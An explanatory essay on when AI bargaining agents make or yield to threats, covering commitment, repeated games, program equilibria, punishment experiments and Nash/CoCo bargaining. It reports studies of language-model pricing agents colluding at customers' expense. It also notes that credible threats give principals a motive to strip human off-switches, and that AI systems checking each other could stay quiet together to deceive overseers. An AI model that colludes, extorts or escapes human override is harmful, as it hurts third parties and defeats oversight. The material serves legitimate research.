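# When AI bargaining agents should make or yield to threats

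## What is a threat, and what makes one credible?

A threat is an attempt to change what someone does by announcing a harm that will follow if they do not comply. Trade unions threaten strikes, companies threaten lawsuits and states threaten war. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how such threats work. Computer scientists now study them too, because software agents, many of them running on language models, are beginning to negotiate for people and organisations whose interests conflict. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it negotiates for. The principal has to decide which threats the agent should make, resist or give in to.

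Two shopkeepers, Alice and Bob, compete in the same town, and each uses a software agent to negotiate. Alice's agent tells Bob's agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, Alice will spend $100 on advertisements disparaging his business. (The example is adapted from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in which only Bob has an agent.) The advertisements would not win Alice enough customers to cover their cost. If Bob's agent gives in, Bob loses a market. If it refuses and Alice's agent carries out the threat, Alice is $100 poorer, Bob's reputation suffers, and nobody gains anything.

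### Threats and warnings

Alice's message is a threat because of what we supposed about the advertisements. A *threat* is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where the harm would not be worth inflicting if it could not influence that party. Here Alice is the *threatener* and Bob is the *target*. If the advertisements would instead bring Alice $300 of extra business for as long as Bob stayed in town, she would run them anyway, and her message would be a *warning*, a statement of what the speaker would do anyway, in its own interest, if the other party does not comply.

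The economist Thomas Schelling drew nearly the same line in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). For him, a threatener says it will do something that it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want the police there, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat. The philosopher Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, instead distinguishes a warning, which reports a situation that exists independently of the report, from a threat, which creates the situation.

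Under these definitions, a lender's letter saying "Pay your mortgage or lose the house" is a warning, even though it is worded like extortion. When a borrower stops paying, the lender gets its money back by taking the house and selling it, and it would do so even if the borrower never opened the letter. An agent that follows the popular rule "never give in to threats" and identifies threats by their wording will lose its principal's home.

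Suppose instead that the house has lost so much value that repossession would cost the lender more than the sale would bring in, and that the lender would write off the loan if it had no hope of frightening the borrower into paying. The same letter is now a threat. The borrower may be unable to tell, because the difference is in the lender's accounts.

### The button, and the trouble with defaults

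Both definitions compare the harm with the *default*, which is what would have happened otherwise. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Change in Alice's wealth | Change in Bob's wealth |
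|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | −$500 | −$10,000 |

The last row is an *executed threat*, one that the threatener carries out because the target did not yield. (If Bob refuses and Alice backs down, they are back in the first row.)

Baumann uses the default to distinguish three things that people often confuse. An *offer* is a proposal to trade, where both parties change what they do so that each ends up better off than by default. In *extortion*, one party threatens to make the other worse off than by default unless it receives money or some other resource, and carrying out the threat usually harms the extortionist too. *Retaliation* also hurts both parties, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other party did. Suppose Bob has a button that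 destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, Alice faces the same choice as if her own button cost her $2,500.

Without the first row of the table, though, extortion looks exactly like trade. Suppose that instead of a button, Alice has a machine that only Bob can use. It is worth $10,000 to him, and if he does not take it, she must pay $500 to scrap it. She asks for $1,000. Compared with no deal, a sale leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off. In the button case, they gain the same amounts if he pays and she does not press, compared with him refusing and her pressing. The two cases differ only in what happens if Alice never contacts Bob. She then has to pay to scrap the machine and he goes without it, whereas in the button case both keep everything they had.

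Whether something counts as a threat therefore depends on the default, which is hard to define. Baumann tentatively defines it as what a party would have done had it simply pursued its own interest, and he grants that the notion is vague. For example, suppose a law punishes people who walk past the victim of an accident. A pure egoist would walk past, so by that default the law extorts help from him. Yet most people gain from living under such a law, and Baumann allows that it could equally be called a trade.

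Whether a message counts as a threat also depends on when the default is taken. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) compares several answers while developing a legal test of coercion. One is to use what the target expected before the message arrived. But a customer expects its deliveries, so a supplier would be making a threat even if it honestly said that its costs had doubled and it would stop delivering. Schelling's baseline is what the threatener would have had reason to do just before it spoke, and it can make the opposite mistake of counting a threat as a warning. If Alice first arranges matters so that she will have to press the button, and only then tells Bob, Schelling says her message becomes "in effect" a warning. Elhauge instead asks what would have happened if nobody could make the threat. Alice would then never have committed herself to pressing the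 button, so her message still counts as a threat.

For software agents, this last baseline seems the right one to use. A programmer can easily build an agent that *likes* pressing the button when Bob does not pay, but would only do so to get money out of Bob. Judged by the agent's own preferences, its message would still count as a truthful warning. If targets accepted that standard, anyone could turn a threat into a warning by editing a configuration file.

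### Why a threat needs a commitment

In the button case, once Bob has refused, Alice can press the button, which costs her $500 and gains her nothing, or leave it alone at no cost. If she decides only then, she leaves it alone. Bob can predict this, so he refuses, and Alice can predict his refusal, so she never makes the threat.

Schelling (1956) writes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. She does have an incentive to bind herself to carry it out, because a threat that succeeds never has to be executed. Baumann suggests that an agent that follows causal decision theory, always picking the act with the best consequences from now on, may be unable to commit itself to executing a threat, in which case its targets could ignore its threats. Baumann also suggests that such an agent would still give in to a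 sufficiently credible threat from someone else.

Instead of deciding at the last moment, an agent can choose a *policy*, a rule that fixes in advance what it does in every situation it may meet. For example, Alice's policy could be "Demand $1,000, and press the button if Bob does not pay." She could announce this policy and then not follow it, so she also needs a *commitment*, a step that binds an agent to a later action even if that action will then be against its interest. If the commitment gives Bob reason to believe that she will carry out the threat, she has a *credible threat*.

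Schelling lists several such steps. A driver can go too fast to stop in time, so that he can no longer yield. A threatener can hand the final decision to someone who will want to carry out the punishment. Or she can make backing down more expensive for herself. For example, Alice might sign a contract that requires her to pay Carol if Bob refuses and Alice doesn't press. The payment has to exceed $500. Alice would press if it were $600, but at $400 she would rather pay Carol, and Bob knows this, so the contract would achieve nothing.

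Even then the contract has a weakness, which Schelling pointed out in his 1956 essay for a similar bet between a house buyer and a third party. Once Alice is sure to press, Carol expects to collect nothing, so Bob can offer Carol $50 to cancel the contract.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as the target, or more. Schelling imagines someone who demands the last slice of toast and threatens either to throw scrambled eggs at your new suit or to blow his brains out over it. Either way, you will hand over the toast if you know he has arranged things so that he would have to do it. The threatener's own loss doesn't matter if the threat is certain to work, but Schelling concedes that it does if the target might misjudge the situation and refuse. A button that would cost the threatener $500 to press is then a better threat than one that would cost $5,000.

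For Alice's threat to be credible, Bob must believe both that she will press the button if he refuses and that paying will end the threat. *Ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a standard example. The attack works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the data afterwards. Once Bob has paid, Alice has no reason to press, since pressing would still cost her $500. But she still has the button and could demand another $1,000. Unless she can commit to not doing so, Bob gains little by paying.

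Anderson adds that a threat puts pressure only on a target who cannot easily avoid the harm, disable the threatener or retaliate. Every threat gives its target notice, and if you tell a man that you are going to pick his pocket, he moves his wallet. If Bob can move his $10,000 somewhere the button does not reach, Alice's threat puts no pressure on him, however firmly she has committed to carrying it out.

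### What delegation to software changes

Schelling saw in 1956 that appointing an agent can be a commitment. For example, a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay no more than $16,000 for a house, and then cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, holding out for $17,000 is pointless. The commitment works because nobody can change the instructions in time and the other side can see them.

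Software could supply both. Alice can write "press if Bob does not pay" into her agent, give it control of the button and lock herself out. Her reluctance to lose $500 then no longer matters, because she doesn't make the decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, describes AI agents as possible commitment devices that can act on much more complicated conditions than those in a human negotiator's standing orders. People can use this ability to keep promises or to extort others.

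The survey notes that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. If Alice keeps an off switch, as any sensible safety rule would require, Bob has grounds to think that she will use it when the $500 is about to be lost. A principal who wants to make credible threats therefore has a motive to remove the safeguard. The survey's historical parallel is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the automated system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once it had triggered, anyone trying to override it would have had little chance of succeeding.

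Software agents can also provide the second feature, visibility, in ways that human agents cannot. In principle, one agent can read another's code or, failing that, test a copy of the other agent on invented offers. Either would be far better evidence of what the agent will do than a written threat. As of 2025, however, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that reading one another's code had yet to find practical applications. One obstacle is that a principal can show one program and run another.

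Even if all that were solved, open code might favour either the threatener or the target. Baumann considers the extreme case, in which each agent can simulate the other perfectly, and finds no obvious answer. Alice's agent might see that Bob's never pays and so make no threat, but it is just as plausible that Bob's agent would see that Alice's will press its threat regardless, and pay. He also reports an argument that the *worse* predictor may come out ahead. If Bob's agent can foresee everything Alice does while she cannot read it at all, she can commit herself, confident that it will notice.

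### Efficient outcomes and socially optimal ones

Judging the effects of threats requires a way to rank outcomes, and two are common. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. It is *socially optimal* if it ranks highest under a stated rule for weighing the interests of all affected parties.

In the button case, an executed threat leaves Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. This outcome is not Pareto-efficient, because both would have done better had she never threatened. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000, which is Pareto-efficient because any dollar returned to Bob has to come from Alice. Whether the payment is also socially optimal depends on the rule used to rank outcomes. Under a rule that prefers whichever outcome leaves the poorer party richest, it is not, because the first row of the table leaves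 each of them with $10,000. Under a rule that adds up everyone's wealth, the payment and the first row tie at $20,000, so the rule gives no reason to object to the extortion.

Schelling drew a related distinction between the "efficiency" side of bargaining, where the parties look for changes that benefit both, and the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other. Alice's threat is purely distributional. It works by moving the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Before she committed herself, failing to agree would have cost neither of them anything, but now it would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. Bob pays $1,000 to avoid a loss he would not have faced without her threat.

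## Can threats make everyone better off?

Alice's button could only take money from Bob or destroy it. Some other threats leave both sides richer, and they do so with the least loss when nobody has to carry them out.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a yard behind their shops. Each month, each shopkeeper's agent either pays towards the upkeep (*cooperates*) or leaves the bill to the other (*defects*). The table shows each shopkeeper's monthly gain in hundreds of dollars, with Alice's first.

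| | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same is true for Bob, so they each get 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Economists call this game the *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

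### A punishment that never happens

Now suppose the agents play every month, with no fixed last month, and both follow the policy "Cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever." Whether this sustains cooperation depends on how much they care about later months. Say that a dollar next month counts δ times as much as a dollar now, where δ is between 0 and 1. δ is lower if an agent is impatient or if one of the shops may soon close.

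If Bob always cooperates, he gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). If he defects, he gets 5 this month and 1 in every month after that, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2.

If Bob defects, he gains 2 once and then loses 2 every month after that. Defecting is not worth it if next month counts at least half as much to him as this one. Neither agent ever defects, so neither punishes, and both get 3 a month.

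Alice doesn't need to bind herself to this punishment as she did with the button. Once she expects Bob to defect forever, defecting is her best reply, since it gets her 1 instead of 0. By the definitions in the previous section, her announcement is therefore closer to a warning than to a threat. But a month into the punishment, both would gain by agreeing to start afresh, and if Bob expects Alice to accept that, he has less reason to cooperate in the first place.

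Cooperation also breaks down if both agents know which month is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that month, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last month whatever happens, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the month before, and so on back to the first.

### The folk theorem

The yard game is one case of a general result called the *folk theorem*. Each agent can secure some minimum payoff whatever the other does. In the yard game this is 1 a month, which an agent gets by always defecting. By the folk theorem, if agents are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more than its minimum on average can be an *equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

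Threats can also sustain bad patterns. Suppose Bob has to cooperate every month while Alice cooperates only every other month, and both defect forever if either breaks this rule. Alice averages 4 and Bob 1.5, which together is less than the 6 they could have had. Bob still does better than the 1 a month he would get after breaking the rule, so he complies if δ is at least about 0.85. It is also an equilibrium for both to defect every month.

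Harsher punishments make this worse. If Alice also has a button that can ruin Bob, he can no longer guarantee himself 1 a month. More patterns of play then become stable, and in each new pattern somebody gets no more than they could previously guarantee themselves. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call it an existence theory rather than a selection theory.

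### Enforcement in a single round

Agents that can read each other's code may not need the repeated months. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked this out in 2004, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restate his argument. Alice and Bob play the yard game once, each through a program that receives the other's program as input. The simplest version, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, trace to a 1984 paper by McAfee, works like this:

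1. Alice submits a program that compares Bob's code with its own. If the two are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.
2. Bob submits the same program. Both programs find a match and cooperate, so Alice and Bob get 3 each.
3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and the most he can get is 1.

Neither can gain by switching to another program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. The punishment comes in the same round as the offence, so it works even if the agents don't care about the future.

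However, the code has to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if Bob adds a comment to his copy, the other copy will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two principals who hire different programmers would therefore never cooperate.

One remedy, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), is to have the program look for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if they may search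 for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other to go first.

Caspar Oesterheld's version (2019) has each program simulate the other instead. Simulation alone would never end, because Alice's program would run Bob's, which would run Alice's, and so on. To prevent this, each program cooperates outright with a probability of 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, at a program that cooperates outright. Every program above it copies that move, so both cooperate. If Bob instead submits a program that always defects, Alice's cooperates with it only 5% of the time, and Bob expects 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 instead of the 3 he would get by cooperating. Bob can write his program however he likes, as long as it cooperates.

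Reading code doesn't rule out bad outcomes either, because two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. Real agents will usually know much less than each other's full code, perhaps only which company built the other agent or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this kind of partial knowledge, and in their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more.

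### What happens when people can punish

In the yard game, Alice punishes by no longer paying for upkeep, which saves her money, whereas pressing the button cost her $500. Most experiments on punishment have studied the kind that costs the punisher money, using a *public goods game*.

In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others end with 24 each.

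Now suppose players can see what the others contributed and pay one token to take three from someone. If each of the three contributors spends two tokens on punishing the free-rider, he falls from 44 to 26, which is less than he would have had if he had contributed. But the punishment destroys 24 tokens, six of the contributors' and 18 of his. Full cooperation adds 48 tokens to the group's total in a round, so punishing one free-rider once wipes out half of that gain.

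Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known early experiment of this sort in 2000. Players contributed more when they could punish, but their groups did not earn more. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite it among several experiments in which groups often earned less with punishment than without. They add that earnings in these experiments tended to rise as the game went on, because people cooperated more and had less to punish.

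Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) therefore compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. In groups with fixed membership, punishment raised both cooperation and earnings over 50 rounds. Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, quotes Gächter's explanation that once free-riders know there are punishers around, "punishment just works as a threat" and people rarely have to use it. At the end of the game, as theory would suggest, players tried their luck or punished with impunity, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*.

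Engelmann and Nikiforakis note as a limitation that the 50-round experiment restricted how players could punish. Outside a laboratory, someone who has just lost 18 tokens can often find out who took them and retaliate.

People also punish the wrong players. For *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places players punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some of the 16 groups this wiped out the gain in cooperation. National Geographic's *Winners don’t punish* reports from the study's supplementary data that 13 of the 16 groups earned less on average when they could punish.

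The same article describes an experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues in which players could answer a defection either by paying to punish it or by defecting in return. The players who ended up with the least tended to pay for punishment, while the most successful ones defected in return. This suggests that, where possible, an agent should threaten to stop cooperating before it threatens to do damage.

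A much larger experiment helps explain why the earlier results disagree. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, across 360 conditions and 7,100 participants. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In a second, preregistered wave, the drop in earnings was smaller (0.72 to 0.68) and statistically borderline.

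The effect of punishment varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. In the second wave, punishment raised the earnings measure from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best setting and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk. Longer games also helped, but how much depended on whether there was a chat window. A punishment rule that worked in one negotiation may not work in the next, so anyone reusing it should check what has changed.

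### When customers pay for the cooperation

The yard game can also describe two shops setting prices. Here, "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting the other shop. With the same payoffs and the same threat, Alice and Bob again get 3 each, but now the money comes from their customers. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high like this without agreeing to.

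*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports earnings in a simulated market with four sellers. Each seller earns 0.20 per round if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if they compete. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs unchanged earns 0.34. By the formula for the yard game, the threat of competing forever deters that price cut if δ is at least (0.34−0.20)/(0.34−0.08), or about 0.54.

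Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that software can learn such punishments without being programmed to use them. They used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Two of these programs, setting prices against each other repeatedly, settled above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Other economists have disputed this reading. According to Lee, some showed that high prices can also appear because the programs stop experimenting too early, in which case no threat is sustaining those prices.

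In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer learning method and found that it could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. The programs learned to threaten price cuts with punishment, but the punishments were strong enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Prices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and were higher when it repeated that profit came first than when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

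The agents' written plans for the next round suggest that fear of punishment was part of the reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. The actual retaliation was, on average, much milder than the price war the agents planned to avoid. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent lowered its price by about 10 cents for every dollar its rival had cut, and under the other prompt by about 2 cents.

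In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

Later work found that the effect depends heavily on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told some agents to care about the long run and others to care only about the present. Two patient agents set prices 22% above the competitive level, a patient and an impatient agent set them 10% above it, and two impatient agents set them at about the competitive level, much as the formula predicts. With five patient agents, the markup fell to 3%. But when Fish and colleagues added an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price barely changed (1.685 against 1.689), so a principal can't count on a language model to apply the δ it has been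 given.

Some of the high prices do not seem to depend on punishment. Lee ran markets of four sellers with the cheapest models from four companies. Sellers using Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge. In mixed markets, Gemini led prices upwards, but once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. Prices stayed high even though these rivals had little to fear from Gemini.

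How a principal sets up its agent also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that agents which saw the raw history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competition.

Forbidding collusion in the prompt may not be enough. Lee reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which such a ban did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

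Outsiders other than customers can also lose. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cases where people have AI systems check on each other. If each system is tempted to report the other's misconduct, then keeping quiet together is "cooperation" in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and everything that helps Alice and Bob maintain their yard also helps the two systems deceive their overseers.

### Contracts and mediators

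Alice and Bob could also sign a contract under which anyone who defects while the other cooperates owes the cooperator 3. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting as well. So each does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, even if they play only once.

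A contract still relies on a threat, but a court carries out the threat, and the penalty compensates the injured party instead of just destroying value. This works only if the court can establish who defected, can make them pay, and is willing to enforce the agreement. Courts generally won't enforce an agreement to fix prices, for example, but a firm can threaten a price war without anyone's approval.

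Alternatively, a *mediator*, such as the platform where the agents meet, can change the incentives. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two principals choose whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2.

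The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to whichever principal chooses ordinary language while the other does not. Ordinary language is now the better choice for each principal, whatever the other picks, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. Like the punishment in the yard game, the promise works by changing what would happen in a case that never arises. If the second principal objects to always getting 3, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which format to recommend to both. Each then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

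Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their methods to results from bargaining games between 13 language models. They calculated that total welfare would rise by about 30% if a platform recommended certain models and gave vouchers to principals who followed the advice. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total welfare. Limiting everyone to one company's models would raise total welfare by 11%, but only if the platform also removed an outdated model from the list. If that model remained available, the principals could end up worse off than with no restriction.

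A higher total doesn't always mean that everyone gains. In another of their examples, banning a market-price tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the principal who could have used the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85. A decentralised system may also have nobody who can ban a tool or pay a bonus, and that is when threats are most useful to agents.

### When a threat does good

A threat can help the parties only if they can tell when someone has defected. If Alice notices only a fraction *q* of Bob's defections, the condition for the yard game becomes δ ≥ 1/(1+*q*). The threshold is 1/2, as before, when she notices all of them, and 2/3 when she notices half. Similarly, in the pricing experiments, when Keppo and colleagues gave one of two agents less information about past prices than the other, the markup fell from 22% to 7%.

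False alarms are just as serious. Suppose Alice's agent mistakes cooperation for defection in 2% of months. If it punishes forever, cooperation lasts 50 months on average and never comes back. If both agents instead defect for three months and then resume cooperating, they spend about 6% of their time punishing and average about 2.9 a month. The shorter punishment requires slightly more patience: ignoring errors, δ must be at least 0.54. A two-month punishment requires at least 0.62, and a one-month punishment is never enough, because Bob would gain 2 now and lose only 2 later. An agent should therefore punish only for as long as it takes to make defecting unprofitable.

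The parties also need to agree on what they are enforcing. If Alice's agent thinks it is fair to split the bill equally, and Bob's thinks whoever uses the yard more should pay more, each will see the other as the defector. Both will then punish, believing that they are only responding. Being able to talk beforehand matters here, as it did in the public goods experiments, but talking may not help agents that have already committed to incompatible demands.

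Even if Alice and Bob get all of this right, they might gain at their customers' expense. The yard game and the pricing game have the same payoff table, so an agent that looks only at its principal's gains and the other party's cannot tell them apart. It also needs information about who else is affected and a reason to care about them, but the agents in the pricing experiments were instructed to maximise profit.

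## Who gains when agreement is reached under threat?

In the yard game, Alice and Bob can do each other equal harm, so they end up with 3 each. In the button example, only Alice can threaten harm. We had her demand $1,000 for not pressing the button, but that figure was arbitrary. Bob would rather pay $9,999 than lose $10,000, and Alice would rather accept $1 than spend $500 on pressing. In the standard theory of bargaining, the payment falls between these extremes and is generous to Alice.

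### Choosing the disagreement point

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining takes the disagreement point as given. In it, the parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point. If they can pay each other, and each values every dollar equally, this means splitting the gains in half. For example, if they have $10 in gains to divide, an even split gives a product of 25, while a split of $6 and $4 gives 24.

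Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where the parties can make threats. The disagreement point is now something they choose:

1. Each party picks a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree.
2. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
3. The parties agree on something better and split the gains as before.

Each party picks its threat knowing how step 3 will go. A threat is therefore good if it moves the split in the threatener's favour, even if carrying it out would leave the threatener badly off.

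In the button case, Bob has nothing to threaten with. If Alice threatens to press, the disagreement point is −$500 for her and −$10,000 for him, a joint loss of $10,500. If they agree, nobody presses, which saves them $10,500, or $5,250 each when split equally. Alice ends up with −500 + 5,250 = $4,750 and Bob with −10,000 + 5,250 = −$4,750, so Bob pays her $4,750.

More generally, let *a* and *b* be what Alice and Bob would get if they carried out their threats, and let *M* be the most they can get between them by agreeing. Alice then gets

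*a* + (*M* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*M* + *a* − *b*)/2,

and Bob gets (*M* − *a* + *b*)/2. In the button case *M* is 0, so Alice gets half the difference between their payoffs under her threat, (−500 + 10,000)/2. Each extra dollar of damage she can threaten earns her 50 cents, and each extra dollar that pressing would cost her takes 50 cents away. Even a button that cost $9,000 to press would earn her $500.

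Bob can reduce his payment by making a threat too. If he also threatens to press his own button from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which costs her $2,000 and him $1,000, *a* − *b* falls from $9,500 to $8,500, and he pays $4,250 instead of $4,750. (This assumes his losses can reach $11,000, so he could end up in debt.) The threat saves him $500 even if nobody presses the button, which gives both shopkeepers a reason to get buttons that would do the other more damage.

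All of these agreements are Pareto-efficient, meaning neither side could do better without the other doing worse, even though they were extorted. A principal who checks its agent's deals only for efficiency will not detect the extortion.

The result depends on letting Alice choose the disagreement point. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a distinction that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972 between *variable threats*, where each party can commit itself to some retaliation if the talks fail, and *fixed threats*, where the situation itself determines what happens then. If Alice and Bob negotiate on a platform where they can only walk away if they don't agree, the disagreement point is 0 for each. They then have nothing to split, and Alice gets nothing.

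Alice must also be committed to pressing, which raises the commitment problem again. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which the parties can sign contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's one-off game.

### The CoCo value

Nash's answer doesn't depend much on the details of his model. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that when two parties can pay each other, all the major solutions of this kind give the same result. They call this result the *cooperative-competitive value*, or *CoCo value*, and show how to calculate it without modelling the negotiation.

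The method divides each outcome into two parts. If an outcome gives Alice *a* and Bob *b*, then

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a*+*b*)/2, (*a*+*b*)/2) + ((*a*−*b*)/2, (*b*−*a*)/2).

The first part is the same for both of them, so they agree on what to do about it. In the second part, whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Each player's CoCo value is the best result in the first part plus that player's result in the second when both play to win.

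| | Shared part, for each | Alice's part of the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does not press | $0 | $0 |
| Alice presses | −$5,250 | +$4,750 |

The best shared result is $0, which comes from Alice not pressing. Her best result in the rivalry is $4,750, which comes from pressing. Adding the two results gives Alice $4,750 and Bob −$4,750, the same as before. Alice does not press, as in the first row, but Bob pays her as if she had pressed, as in the second.

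The CoCo value does not always reward extortion. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors, here called Dana and Eli, each choose between an airport with 80 customers a day and a beach with 200. Dana earns $3 per customer and Eli earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The table shows their daily profits in dollars, with Dana's first.

| | Eli at the airport | Eli at the beach |
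|---|---|---|
| Dana at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Dana at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, Dana and Eli both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. They could earn $680 if Eli went to the airport, but he would want compensation. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, so the disagreement point is $300 for Dana and $100 for Eli. Agreeing adds $280, which they split equally, so Dana ends up with $440 and Eli with $240. Eli earns $80 of that at the airport, and Dana pays him the other $160. Since each of them would go to the beach anyway, these "threats" are warnings in our terms, and both vendors end up better off than if they had never talked.

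Kalai and Kalai also show that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- The parties get the highest total available.
- If one party does better than the other in every possible outcome, its value is higher.
- Adding a fixed sum to all of one party's payoffs adds the same sum to its value.
- Adding an option that only mixes existing options at random changes nothing.
- Gaining an option never lowers a party's value.

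None of these mentions threats, yet together they imply that Alice should get $4,750 for owning a button. Anyone who objects to that result has to reject at least one of them, and the last is the obvious one to reject. Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options, since knowing about them can raise the total. That argument is sensible when the option is a place to sell hot dogs, but much harder to defend when the option is a way to ruin Bob.

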